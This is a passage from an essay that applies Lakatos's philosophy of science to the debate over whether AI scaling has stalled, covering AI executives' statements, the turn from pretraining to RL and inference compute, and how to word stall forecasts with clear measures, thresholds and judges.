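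Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is a harder case. In Y Combinator's *How To Build The Future* (2024), he described an almost "religious level of belief" in the company's early days that deep learning would keep improving with scale. He also recalled a flip chart from an early meeting that laid out a plan to build a big unsupervised model (one that learns from raw data, as in pretraining) and then solve RL. If he remembers correctly, o1 came from the second half of an old plan and wasn't an attempt to rescue a failing one. But he told the story about two months after o1 came out, when it suited OpenAI very well. Transformer mentions that OpenAI's researchers were training RL agents on a boat-racing game in the company's earliest days, which shows an early interest in RL but not that anyone had told investors to expect their returns from it.

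In the same interview Altman conceded that OpenAI "could hit some unexpected wall", and he told Y Combinator that conviction is great only until the data comes in. That month he also posted "there is no wall" on X. Like Marcus's title, the post leaves out what the wall would be in. If Altman meant AI capability, the post has held up very well. If he meant pretraining, the record is mixed. GPT-4.5, released three months later, had a lower loss than GPT-4, but OpenAI's releases over the rest of 2025 did not improve on it. A year later, in a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire* (2025), he recalled thinking of the scaling laws as one giant secret, a piece of luck he did not expect to repeat, and said that "breakthrough after breakthrough" had followed. He at least acknowledged openly that the later gains needed further discoveries.

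Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has the best claim to have promised gains from compute in general. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about a hypothesis he had held since 2017, that only a few things matter for progress in AI. He listed seven:

- raw compute
- the quantity of data
- its quality and breadth
- the length of training
- a training objective that can scale very far
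- two technical conditions that keep training numerically stable

Pretraining supplies one such objective and RL another, so on this account moving from pretraining to RL changes nothing essential. But a large gain from anything not on the list would count against the hypothesis. A harness is not on the list, so if Marcus is right that Claude Code is good because of its harness, then Claude Code, which Amodei's company makes, is a counterexample.

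Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, came closer to promising gains from bigger training runs. In a May 2024 talk, he used a picture of a whale to represent the next, much larger system. In Sequoia Capital's *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott on How Far Scaling Laws Will Extend*, he said "we're not at diminishing marginal returns on scale up". Taken literally, this was wrong, because the scaling law has diminishing returns at every size. He seems to have meant that each generation would still bring a useful jump. He explained that outsiders could see a jump only every couple of years because it takes that long to build a supercomputer and train a model on it. He could not say when the next model would come or exactly how good it would be, but he expected it to be cheaper and less fragile.

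Marcus wrote in February 2025 that the whale still hadn't come, and GPT-4.5 came out about a week later. It scored 11 points higher on the ECI than GPT-4, but it was expensive to run and disappointed many users. If GPT-4.5 was the whale, Scott's forecast was half right. That is a reason to trust the next forecast a little less, but not a reason to accuse him of moving the goalposts.

### A new law, announced on stage

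Microsoft's Satya Nadella did change what he said about scaling laws. CRN's *Microsoft Build 2024* (2024) quotes him that May on what was driving progress: "I always come back to the scaling laws." In November, in *Ignite Keynote* (Nadella, 2024), he told customers that these laws were empirical observations, like Moore's law, rather than physical laws, and that some scepticism was healthy. Marcus noted, with some justification, that this was almost the same as the claim in the 2022 essay. Nadella went on to announce "a new scaling law" for inference compute. In January 2025, in *Bangalore AI Tour Keynote* (Nadella, 2025), he added that the pretraining laws still worked but were becoming harder to follow as models and datasets grew.

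Nadella announced the change openly, to a large audience, and used the word "new". In his Fortune article, Marcus agreed that inference compute was to some degree the next big thing, but he thought companies needed it because adding data and compute no longer helped as much as it once had. But the new law ruled out very little, because Nadella gave no equation and no figure for how much a tenfold increase in inference compute would improve performance. He said performance was now doubling roughly every six months but didn't say on what measure, so the claim is nearly impossible to check.

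### Sutskever's narrower use of "scaling"

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found a rival, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that AI research had gone through two ages. From 2012 to 2020 researchers tried ideas, and from about 2020 to 2025 they scaled one recipe, pretraining. He said companies loved pretraining because they knew more compute and data would bring results, which made it a low-risk investment. He thought that now the data was running out, the field would have to go back to trying ideas, "just with big computers".

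Sutskever knew that companies were using huge amounts of compute for RL, but said, "I wouldn't even call it scaling." He thought it was more useful to ask whether RL was the most productive way to use the compute, and admitted that the line between scaling and simply using one's resources was blurry. OpenAI had counted more RL compute as scaling in 2024, when it published charts of accuracy rising steadily with RL compute. Sutskever and OpenAI could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether scaling had ended.

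Three days after the interview came out, Sutskever posted that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) describes the post as walking back his comments. But according to the transcript, he had already said in the interview that 100 times the scale would make a difference "for sure", and had doubted only that it would transform everything. He seems to have been repeating a claim that others had exaggerated.

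The phrase "something important" could mean almost anything, so the post alone rules out very little. Sutskever was more specific in the interview, where he said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but does less well in a later career than a talented classmate who practised for 100. Critics can test this claim. Sutskever would be wrong if a model learned an unfamiliar job about as well as a person after a similar amount of practice, and had gained that ability only through more of the same training.

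### When changing the test is reasonable

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, defends moving the goalposts in a passage headed "Goal post shifting is justified". Patel concedes that AI optimists are often right to accuse pessimists of doing this. But models have passed many tests that once seemed to require human-level intelligence without having the economic effects that people expected from such intelligence. Patel thinks this is because the tests left something out, rather than because the economy is slow to use the models.

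The argument depends on how quickly companies could adopt a system as good as a human worker. Companies hire people all the time, and Patel expects adopting such a system to be much easier, because a company could start another copy of a worker it had already vetted. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. If AI could do their jobs, Patel argues, customers would willingly spend trillions on it, but AI companies' revenue was about four orders of magnitude too low. Revenue has grown quickly in the year since, but the gap is still very large.

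Patel announces the change in a heading, so by the strict definition he has not moved the goalposts. The new test is also falsifiable, since trillions of dollars a year in AI revenue would be hard to explain away. Its weakness is that revenue depends on price as well as ability. Suppose AI did work that now costs $10 trillion in wages, and competition pushed its price down to 1% of those wages. The AI companies would earn only $100 billion, and someone judging by revenue would conclude that the models still could not do the work. A test could avoid that mistake by measuring the paid work AI completes to a professional standard and valuing it at what people would have charged.

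## Whether a new scaling axis is a legitimate rescue

When pretraining results disappointed in 2024, supporters of scaling pointed to RL training and inference compute as new ways to turn computing power into ability. Those who announced the change openly did not unfairly shift the standard for success, but they may still have been protecting a failing theory. No evidence can refute a theory if its supporters add a new part whenever the evidence goes against it. Yet scientists often add parts to theories that conflict with the evidence, and doing so sometimes leads to a great discovery.

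### Neptune and Vulcan

In the early nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's law of gravitation, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where that planet had to be. *The History of Astrometry* (2012) recounts that Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest found Neptune on 23 September 1846, within one degree of that position.

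Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory either. Its closest point to the Sun moves by 5,600 arcseconds a century, while the theory predicts 5,557, according to *The Transits of Extrasolar Planets with Moons* (2011). The difference is about a hundredth of a degree per century. Le Verrier reported it in 1859 and proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun. An amateur astronomer, Edmond Lescarbault, soon announced that he had seen it. Le Verrier admitted that Lescarbault's object was too light to explain the discrepancy but kept believing in Vulcan, according to *Theoretical terms of contemporary cosmology as intellectual artifacts* (2017). Nobody ever confirmed the planet, and in 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity explained Mercury's orbit without it.

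Both times, Le Verrier protected Newton's theory by proposing an unseen planet, which gave astronomers something new to look for. The two proposals were equally reasonable when he made them, and astronomers had to search to find out which planet existed. So RL training and inference compute are not suspect merely because people turned to them when an older method was in trouble.

### Progressive and degenerating changes

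The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a general test for such changes in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). He argued that we should judge a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme, rather than one theory at a time. The theories in a programme share a hard core of claims that its members have decided not to give up. When a prediction fails, they adjust or replace the auxiliary hypotheses that form a protective belt around the core. In Newton's programme, the core consists of the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. The belt includes the list of known planets and assumptions about how the atmosphere bends light.

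A change to the belt is progressive if it predicts new, unexpected facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if it only accommodates known failures, or if its new predictions fail. Lakatos required each step to predict something new, but the predictions only had to come true now and then.

In a 1973 radio talk, *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos gave Halley's comet as an example of progress. Halley used Newton's theory to calculate when the comet would return, and it came back after he and Newton had died. Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism. He thought it had made bold predictions that failed, such as the impoverishment of the working class, and had then explained each failure afterward.

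At first Lakatos counted a prediction as novel only if nobody yet knew the fact it predicted. By that standard, Einstein would have got no credit for explaining Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* says Lakatos later accepted an amendment by his colleague Elie Zahar. Under the amendment, predicting a known fact also counts if the programme's core was not designed to explain it and no rival predicts it.

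Lakatos also distinguished three ways in which a change can be ad hoc:

- It predicts nothing new, as when someone escapes a refutation by redefining a word.
- It makes new predictions, but none of them comes true. Vulcan fits this description.
- It makes new predictions that come true, but it is a patch with no connection to the programme's own plan for solving problems.

The last of these matters a great deal for AI. If anything that raises test scores could count as part of the scaling programme, the programme would progress whenever anyone in the field had a good idea.

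### Can the scaling hypothesis fail?

Three months before OpenAI announced o1, *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) separated a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. The weak version is that a model's loss on unseen data falls as a power law of training compute. The strong version is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls.

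They argue that the weak version is falsifiable, since the loss could flatten out, but uninteresting by itself, because people care about loss only for what it reveals about ability. The strong version matters more but cannot be falsified, because it does not say which abilities will appear or when. If the next model can do something surprising, the hypothesis seems confirmed, and if it can't, a supporter can say the surprise will come with the model after that.

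Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also cite research suggesting that abilities can seem to emerge suddenly because of how they are scored. Suppose a problem has ten steps, and successive models get each step right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time. Their chances of getting all ten right are 0.1%, 3% and 35%. Scoring only complete solutions makes the ability seem to appear almost suddenly, even though accuracy on single steps rises steadily and could have been used to forecast the result.

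The weak version needs tighter wording. They put the size of the exponent between 0.1 and 0.35, but Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.050 for language models in 2020, so on a literal reading the hypothesis had already failed. A better test would be whether a large run lands on the curve fitted to smaller ones. Developers can check this privately, but outsiders mostly can't.

The strong version has become somewhat easier to test since 2024, because people have made more definite claims about abilities. The S-curves of liujch1998 give an expected score on each task at each level of loss. Pachocki's forecast of "transformative capabilities" near a loss of 0.70 specifies when they should appear, but not which abilities they are. If OpenAI reaches that loss and nothing much happens, he will have been wrong, provided people agree beforehand on what counts as transformative.

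The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 has also ruled out one reading of the strong version, that new abilities come only from lower loss. The 2024 verdict on the strong version still holds for supporters who predict only that there will be surprises.

### Two possible cores for the scaling programme

Nobody has written down an official core for the scaling programme. This fits Lakatos's view that a core develops slowly, by trial and error. At least two candidates are plausible, and they lead to different verdicts on the events of 2024.

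| | Narrow core | Broad core |
|---|---|---|
| Central claim | Training larger models on more text is enough to reach general intelligence | General methods that can use more and more compute will beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge |
| Protective belt | The exponent, the ratio of text to model size, the choice of text | All of these, and also the choice of which general methods to scale |
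| The turn to RL and inference | Gives up the core | Changes the belt |
| Evidence against the core | Much larger pretraining runs stop bringing new abilities | Hand-designed systems beat general methods in many fields, although compute is plentiful |

Chinchilla is a good example of a progressive change under either core. The rule for dividing compute between model size and training text was part of the protective belt. Hoffmann and colleagues proposed a new rule that led to a surprising prediction about a smaller model, and the prediction came true when they built that model.

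Pretraining is part of the narrow core, so someone who holds that core cannot count o1 as a success for scaling. If developers needed RL and longer reasoning to get the abilities they wanted, then more text and larger models were not enough. If they used RL only because it was cheaper, the narrow core might still be true. Someone who holds the broad core sees pretraining as one method among several, and can accept a replacement without giving up the core, just as astronomers added Neptune to the list of planets without giving up Newton's laws.

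The evidence about which core people held before the turn is mixed. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin trace the hypothesis partly to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued in 2019 that general methods of learning and search, which can use growing compute, had repeatedly beaten methods based on human knowledge, for example in chess and Go. A chess program searches while choosing a move, so Sutton's claim covered inference compute five years before o1. But Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's own definition, from June 2024, tied the hypothesis to training compute. They were describing what people in the field meant at the time, which suggests that many had something closer to the narrow core in mind.

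### What the turn to RL and inference predicted

On the public record, the new axes came before the trouble they supposedly explained away, since OpenAI announced o1 two months before the reports about Orion. Insiders may well have known about the problems earlier, but that would not count against them. Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune was legitimate even though he made it to explain known discrepancies in Uranus's orbit.

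o1's own exam results are not novel predictions, because OpenAI had built the model to solve that kind of problem. The charts published with o1 are more useful, since anyone could extend their lines. If one extends the RL line as Ord read it, four tenfold increases in RL compute should raise accuracy on the AIME from 26% to about 92%, and OpenAI's later chart, which included o3, reached 88%. This is a respectable result for an extrapolation, although the two charts probably overlap, so only the upper part was a fresh test. It also concerns a single exam, and OpenAI never presented the line as a forecast.

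OpenAI also wrote that the constraints on the new approach differed from those on pretraining. This implied that models could keep improving while pretraining loss stood still, which a believer in the narrow core would not have expected. Models did improve this way, but OpenAI already had much of the improvement when it made the claim, since o1 accounts for 14 of the 18 ECI points between GPT-4o and o3. The better evidence is GPT-5.2, which scored about 11 points higher than o1 by December 2025, even though OpenAI's pretraining loss was still close to GPT-4's.

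Other statements from 2024 were much vaguer, such as Brown's hope that models would think for weeks and Nadella's remark about a new scaling law. Longer reasoning did turn out to be useful, but almost any improvement would have fitted these statements.

The range of tasks that improved is also evidence for the new axes. The gains in coding and computer use went beyond the closed domains where Marcus had expected o1's method to work best, and a result that a rival did not expect is stronger evidence than one that everybody expected. The evidence would be stronger still if supporters had named the tasks in advance, or if the largest gains had come on work that software can't check.

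If the core is defined broadly, the turn to RL and inference was progressive. It implied that models would keep improving without lower pretraining loss, and they did in 2025. The prediction was fairly exact for one exam and loose for almost everything else. The 2026 results are weaker evidence because pretraining was improving again by then, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the gains came from pretraining and how much from RL and inference.

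The programme's record is much weaker if its core is defined narrowly. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely fell through 2025, and the gains from RL count towards a different programme. A degenerating programme can recover, and the faster fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 may be a recovery. But under the narrow core, the gains count only if they came from scale, and they may have come from better training text or algorithms.

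A defender of either core can also make a degenerating move. For example, the report that Anthropic was using Claude 3.5 Opus privately may have been right, but using it to defend scaling gave outsiders nothing new to test.

### What the symbolic programme predicted

The core of Marcus's rival programme is the claim that deep learning alone will not produce general intelligence, and that AI also needs explicit rules and symbols. Its protective belt covers which symbolic methods to use and how to connect them to a neural network.

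Marcus offered a bet about GPT-4's failures that was specific enough that he could lose it, but it was not a novel prediction in Lakatos's sense, because Scott Alexander expected the same result.

Marcus's prediction that larger models would be no more trustworthy was a better one, because many supporters of scaling expected the opposite. But a fair test requires models that differ only in pretraining, and most released models also differ in post-training.

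The programme's main success is its prediction that hybrids would be the best way forward. Developers put language models inside harnesses made of ordinary code, and the results were useful enough to sell. Nothing in the narrow core implied this would happen, so Marcus deserves some credit. But he did not say which symbolic parts would help, on which tasks or by how much, and he used "symbolic" so broadly that hardly any commercial AI product could have counted against him.

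A more precise version would have been easier to test and might well have failed. Suppose Marcus had predicted that no language model would master competition mathematics without symbolic tools. GPT-5.2's perfect score on the 2025 AIME, without tools, would have refuted him. If he had replied that a rule-based program graded the model's practice problems during training, he would have been stretching "symbolic" to cover the counterexample, which is the kind of redefinition Lakatos called ad hoc.

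Judging by these claims, the symbolic programme has produced one loose prediction that came true, and much of the work since then has been relabelling other people's successes. That is a poor record, though it is more Marcus's than the whole field's. Lakatos insisted that a programme is more than the beliefs of the person associated with it, and other researchers on symbolic methods may have made more precise predictions.

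Researchers in both programmes can claim credit for a system such as Claude Code. Lakatos used the term "competitive symbiosis" for a similar situation, in which scientists graft a new programme onto an older one that contradicts it. To earn more than a share of the credit, symbolic researchers could predict, before anyone runs the test, that upgrading only the harness will raise a system's score more than upgrading only the model. If they were right about several fields in a row, their programme would be clearly progressive.

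### Engineers are not astronomers

One objection is that Lakatos wrote about theories, whereas AI companies build products. A company that changes its method when the old one gets expensive is not rescuing a theory, any more than a carmaker is when it starts selling electric cars.

This is a fair defence of the engineers, but Lakatos's test applies to the general claim about what more compute will bring. Investors, regulators and forecasters rely on that claim, and it can be true or false whatever the engineers intended. A developer can have excellent reasons to drop pretraining for RL even if the person who promised that pretraining would be enough was wrong.

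An AI company can sometimes make its own forecast come true by spending more money, whereas Le Verrier could not make Neptune appear that way. Lakatos worried that a brilliant school with rich backers might push "any fantastic programme ahead". A developer with enough money could reach a predicted score by an absurdly expensive route, so a forecast about scaling is much more informative if it includes a price, or at least an amount of compute.

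### How long should anyone wait?

Paul Feyerabend raised a different difficulty in Lakatos and Musgrave's volume. He argued that Lakatos's standards have practical force only with a time limit, because a programme that looks degenerate may be about to recover. But any limit would be arbitrary: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

A research programme can be dismissed as degenerating too early. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a 1974 paper, written with Lakatos's encouragement, which judged that attempts to explain group differences in IQ by environment were degenerating. Thirteen years later James Flynn published evidence of large rises in IQ between generations, which genetic differences could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead.

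Lakatos replied that he was appraising programmes, not telling scientists what to work on. He said scientists may stick with a programme that is doing badly, as long as they don't deny its bad record. But he also said that journals should refuse their papers and foundations should refuse them money, which seems a lot like advice. Feyerabend thought this left Lakatos with a dilemma. Standards that require scientists to abandon a failing programme may end one that would have recovered, but standards without that requirement are hardly different from having none.

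For AI forecasts, the first half of Lakatos's reply is good enough. A person who said in late 2025 that OpenAI's pretraining had a poor recent record was right, but anyone who concluded that the company should abandon pretraining would have regretted it within months. That decision depends on the cost of another attempt as well as on the record. The forecast itself can set a time limit. If someone predicts a result by the end of 2027, we can decide whether the prediction failed without a general rule for how long to wait.

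### Choosing the core afterwards

The claim that pretraining was never essential is suspiciously convenient when it comes just after pretraining disappoints. Lakatos makes this objection harder to answer, because he allowed historians to fill in a programme's content with hindsight. He thought a history of Niels Bohr's theory of the atom should include electron spin, because spin fits naturally into the original outline, even though Bohr may not have considered it in 1913. A supporter of scaling could likewise argue that RL fits naturally into the programme's original outline.

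The best protection is to look for statements made before the trouble began. Sutton's 2019 argument is good evidence for the broad core. Altman's memory of an old flip chart is weaker evidence because he described it after o1 came out. The documents disagree here, so it is fair to conclude that different people held different cores, and that those who promised success from pretraining alone can't claim Sutton's record as their own.

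Holding supporters to the core they have chosen also helps. Someone who counts the gains from RL as a success for scaling must count a stall in RL as a failure, and cannot go back to judging scaling by pretraining when pretraining is doing well. The broad core survives a wall on any one axis because it doesn't specify which axis will work, but that also means an investor can't use it to estimate how much the next training run will bring. The 2020 scaling law did allow such estimates, at least for loss, but only for pretraining.

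## What a stall prediction must specify

Suppose someone wrote in late 2024 that AI would hit a wall in 2025, without saying whether they meant pretraining or AI as a whole. Over the next year, OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved, while the best ECI score rose from 142.7 (o1) to 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro). Critics could cite the reasoning models to call the forecast refuted even if it was about pretraining, and the forecaster could cite pretraining to call it confirmed even if they had meant AI as a whole. Someone who wrote "there is no wall" about pretraining could similarly cite the reasoning models to claim they were right.

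Metaculus, a site that collects and scores forecasts, recommends a test for catching such wording in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*. The question writer imagines giving the question to a clairvoyant and asks whether that person could say definitely if the event happened. A clairvoyant who had seen every benchmark score and loss curve of 2025 still couldn't say whether AI had hit a wall.

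### Winters, pauses and bubbles

Many published questions about AI slowdowns fail this test. One example is *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?* on Manifold, a prediction market where users write the questions and bet play money. It requires deliberate action against AI and an "apparent pause" in capabilities of at least 12 months. The author named no measure of capability and admitted that the decision would be subjective. Traders had to ask in the comments whether a slowdown in one country would count (no) and whether the pause had to come before 2031 (yes, though the author would wait for one already under way). When someone asked whether a war over Taiwan that wrecked the chip supply would count, the author answered "quite possibly" and advised against "any high confidence in how I will resolve this market". These answers were sensible, but they came after some traders had placed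 their bets.

Other authors avoid measuring capability by asking about money. *The Prospect of an AI Winter* defines a winter as a fall of at least 50% in yearly AI investment. Manifold's *AI bubble pops in 2026?* depends on share prices, including those of Apple and Tesla. These criteria have definite thresholds, but shares can fall because interest rates rise, and models can keep improving while investors lose money. For Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028?*, at least three major news outlets must also call the downturn an "AI bubble burst" or something equivalent, but they might call it a "correction" instead. Metaculus tells its moderators to avoid questions that depend on particular wording, because people often choose vaguer words.

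RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the current AI bubble burst before the next midterm elections* (2025) relies on the burst being "clear and unmistakeable after the fact". Two years after the reports about Orion, people still disagree about whether pretraining had hit a wall, so it is risky to rely on hindsight to judge a stall prediction.

### Nine clauses

A stall prediction needs at least the following clauses. The better wordings fit together into one question about overall capability.

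| Clause | Bad wording | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | AI will hit a wall | The best AI systems' general capability will stall |
| Measure and publisher | Models will stop getting smarter | The measure is the highest general ECI score that Epoch AI publishes |
| Baseline and threshold | Progress will slow significantly | The record will rise by less than 7 points in two years, a quarter of the 28 points that the trend of 14 a year implies |
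| Window | In the next few years | From 31 December 2026 to 31 December 2028, by release date |
| Spending limit | At a reasonable cost | Any spending that Epoch AI accepts; a separate question sets a limit of $10 a task |
| Systems | Frontier AI | Systems that the public can buy or download, with any tools that the tests allow |
| Failure of the measure | (nothing) | If Epoch AI drops the index or warns that it no longer separates the best models, use its official successor; if there is none, the question is void |
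| Judge | It will be obvious | A named person with no stake in the outcome decides by 31 July 2029 and publishes the reasons |
| Probability | A stall is a real possibility | 12% |

The 12% is only an example.

The baseline must be a number because the recent rate can vary a lot with the period measured. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, the best score rose by 3.2 points between April and October 2025, or about 7 points a year, and then by 8.3 points in the next five months, or about 20 a year. A threshold of a quarter of the "recent rate" would have been less than 2 points a year by the first figure and 5 by the second. *METR Time Horizons* includes a slowdown scenario in which the doubling time of METR's measure goes from 3.5 months back to 7, which would count as normal progress if the baseline were METR's original trend.

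Published scores also change. Epoch AI fits its index to all the data together, so a new result can move an old model's score. It has published both 153.06 and 153.99 for Gemini 3 Pro. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and Epoch AI later put it at 169. A one-year window would set the stall threshold at 3.5 points, hardly more than that 3-point difference, which is a good reason to use two years. The judge should also take the starting and final scores from the same edition of the index. The prediction also needs the word "general", because GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version of the index and 164 on the software version.

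Sometimes a measure disappears. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey of 421 forecasters. One question was whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion from medium to high. The median forecaster gave this a 40% chance, but OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, so the question had no answer.

Saturation is more dangerous, because a score that has no room to rise looks like a stall. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, METR's test suite had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Cotra notes that the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. A question about time horizons would have needed a rule for moving to a harder suite. Specifying "the newest version" is not enough, because a new suite can change the scores of old models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) attributes the changes in its estimates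 for existing models mainly to changes in the tasks and random noise. The starting model therefore needs a score on the new suite as well.

Progress can also seem to stall because nobody tested the best models. In May 2026 METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon. The 2025 survey's final score on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems, came from Gemini 3 Pro's results on only five of them, and newer models might have done better. A careful author would give Epoch AI six months after the window closes to score late releases, and void the question if it still hadn't scored the flagship models of three named companies.

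Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* is one of the better existing questions. It has a named judge, Eli Lifland, and rules for what happens if Epoch AI rescales the index. But its rule that a system counts only if it costs no more than paying people to do the same tasks equally well is hard to apply. Epoch AI takes some of its scores from developers and outside leaderboards, which need not follow that rule. The index combined 37 benchmarks when the question opened, so Lifland might have to remove expensive results from several of them and recalculate the index. It is simpler to accept Epoch AI's published score and ask separately about the best result on a single benchmark at a fixed price.

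The choice of judge matters because even careful wording leaves gaps. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about whether restaurants would regularly sell a dish made of cultured meat for less than $100. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what counted as "regularly" or "a restaurant", and the bettors needed an arbiter. Agreeing on one is easier at the start, when neither side knows who will need a favourable ruling. The judge should also not be competing. Lifland explains in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that he stayed anonymous on the 2025 leaderboard because he decided the answers.

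A stall prediction must give a probability for the event itself. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts what share of the panel would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as best describing AI progress at the end of 2030. Its report first presented the answers as probabilities of each scenario. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected this after a critic pointed out that an average answer of 23% for "rapid" is a forecast of how people will vote, not a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) also objects that even the slow scenario comes close to AGI. Someone who expected AI to stop improving next year would have had to choose the same option as someone who expected it to reach nearly human level by 2030.

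### The paradigm clause

None of these clauses covers what happens if developers change their method, so a stall prediction also needs a paradigm clause. Manifold's *If the progress of AI experiences a slowdown before 2030* lacks one. It lists possible causes, including a shortage of training data, which traders put at 57%, but it doesn't define "slowdown". Suppose text runs short and RL makes up for it. One trader could say that the shortage slowed pretraining, and another that AI never slowed. Unclear cases settle at 50% by default, which doesn't resolve the disagreement.

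One solution is to name the permitted methods:

> The forecast covers gains from pretraining only. Gains from RL, longer reasoning or a better harness do not count.

This suits a critic who thinks pretraining is running out. But a judge can't work out how much of a released model's ECI score came from pretraining, so the author needs a measure that the excluded methods don't affect, such as pretraining loss. Kaplan also warned that developers could move next-token prediction into the RL stage, so the definition of pretraining must not depend on the developer's label. It could cover any training to predict the next token of existing text.

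Another solution is to permit everything:

> Any method counts, including one that nobody has invented yet, provided that no person helps during the task.

The judge then doesn't need to know how the system works, and the forecaster can't complain later that the gains came from reasoning or symbolic tools. Khoja took this approach in *AI and Its Consequences* when turning "no wall" into dated predictions. One was an 85% chance that a frontier system would score over 90% on the coding test SWE-Bench Verified by the end of August 2026. Anyone can check that prediction, but it resolves the same way whether pretraining, RL or a better harness produced the score. Someone who expects pretraining to stall while AI keeps improving can't use a prediction like this to forecast the stall.

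Separate questions about each scaling axis let people predict that one will stall while another advances. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* came close to this in early 2025. It listed progress in reasoning separately from a sign that scaling had not entirely stalled, which was a larger model that improved on many fronts at once, "like GPT-3.5 → GPT-4" and unlike the step from GPT-4o to o1. But it didn't set a threshold or say who would decide whether a model met it, so there was no way to settle whether GPT-4.5, released soon afterwards, qualified.

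The question about overall capability in the table could have this partner:

> Will the lowest pretraining loss that OpenAI reports on its current test set fall by less than 0.025 between 31 December 2026 and 31 December 2028?

At the average rate since GPT-4, about 0.05 a year, the loss would fall by about 0.10 in two years. The threshold is a quarter of that, or about 0.025. If the baseline were the faster rate of 2026, the threshold would be 0.078, and a fall of 0.05 would count as a stall, which it does not under the average rate. The question is void if OpenAI stops reporting the loss or changes the test text without rescoring its older models.

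The author also has to decide how the prediction resolves if developers agree to limit their loss, as Pachocki has proposed. The easiest rule to apply is to resolve it as "yes" whatever the reason for the stall, because outsiders often can't tell whether developers chose to stall or failed to improve. But a "yes" under that rule would not show that the returns to compute had dropped.

### If pretraining stalls, will everything else?

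People who agree about pretraining may still disagree about how much depends on it. A conditional question isolates that disagreement:

> If OpenAI's loss falls by less than 0.025 in the window, will the best ECI score rise by less than 7 points?

If the loss falls further, the question is void. Manifold's *Contingent on AI being perceived as a threat* also becomes void if its condition isn't met, although the size of the slowdown is to be decided "somewhat subjectively".

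Suppose two forecasters both give a 30% chance that pretraining stalls, and a 5% chance of an overall stall if it doesn't. One thinks RL and inference can sustain progress without pretraining gains, and gives a 10% chance of an overall stall if pretraining stalls. The other sees pretraining as a bottleneck and gives 80%. Their probabilities of an overall stall are then 6.5% and 27.5%, and they differ only because the forecasters disagree about what happens if pretraining stalls.

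Ivanov's results on open-weight models support the lower figure. Those models kept 52% of their usual pace without any fall in loss. If the frontier did the same, the best ECI score would rise about 15 points in two years, twice the threshold.

An answer to a conditional question doesn't prove cause and effect. If a recession cut every AI budget, pretraining and overall capability might stall together without either holding back the other. Conditional questions are also often voided because their condition isn't met. In this example, there is a 70% chance that the forecasters will learn nothing about who was right.

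### Four futures to check before publishing

Before publishing, the author should work out the answers in four possible futures. Each question must have exactly one answer in every row.

| Future | Fall in loss | Rise in best ECI score | Pretraining stall? | Overall stall? | "AI hits a wall"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stall | 0.01 | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only pretraining stalls | 0.01 | 25 | Yes | No | Disputed |
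| Only overall capability stalls | 0.10 | 3 | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Neither stalls | 0.10 | 25 | No | No | No |

The loose wording fails in the two middle rows, the ones people argue about. The conditional question also passes, resolving yes in the first row, no in the second and void in the other two.

Results right at the thresholds are also worth trying. A rise of exactly 7.0 points is not "less than 7", so it isn't a stall. It also helps if someone who disagrees with the author fills in the answers independently. If their answer differs in any row, the wording needs more work.

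### Two probabilities are better than one

The Brier score is a common way to grade forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better.

Suppose Ana gives an 80% chance that pretraining stalls and a 10% chance that overall capability stalls, while Ben gives 10% and 80%. If each must give a single probability for "a wall", and both think the judge is equally likely to mean either kind of stall, both will say 45%. If pretraining then stalls while overall capability keeps rising, they will get the same score, even though Ana's separate forecasts were much more accurate.

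| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Score on pretraining | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 |
| Score on overall capability | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |
| Average of the two | 0.025 | 0.725 |
| Score on "a wall", if the judge means pretraining | (0.45 − 1)² = 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Score on "a wall", if the judge means overall capability | (0.45 − 0)² = 0.20 | 0.20 |

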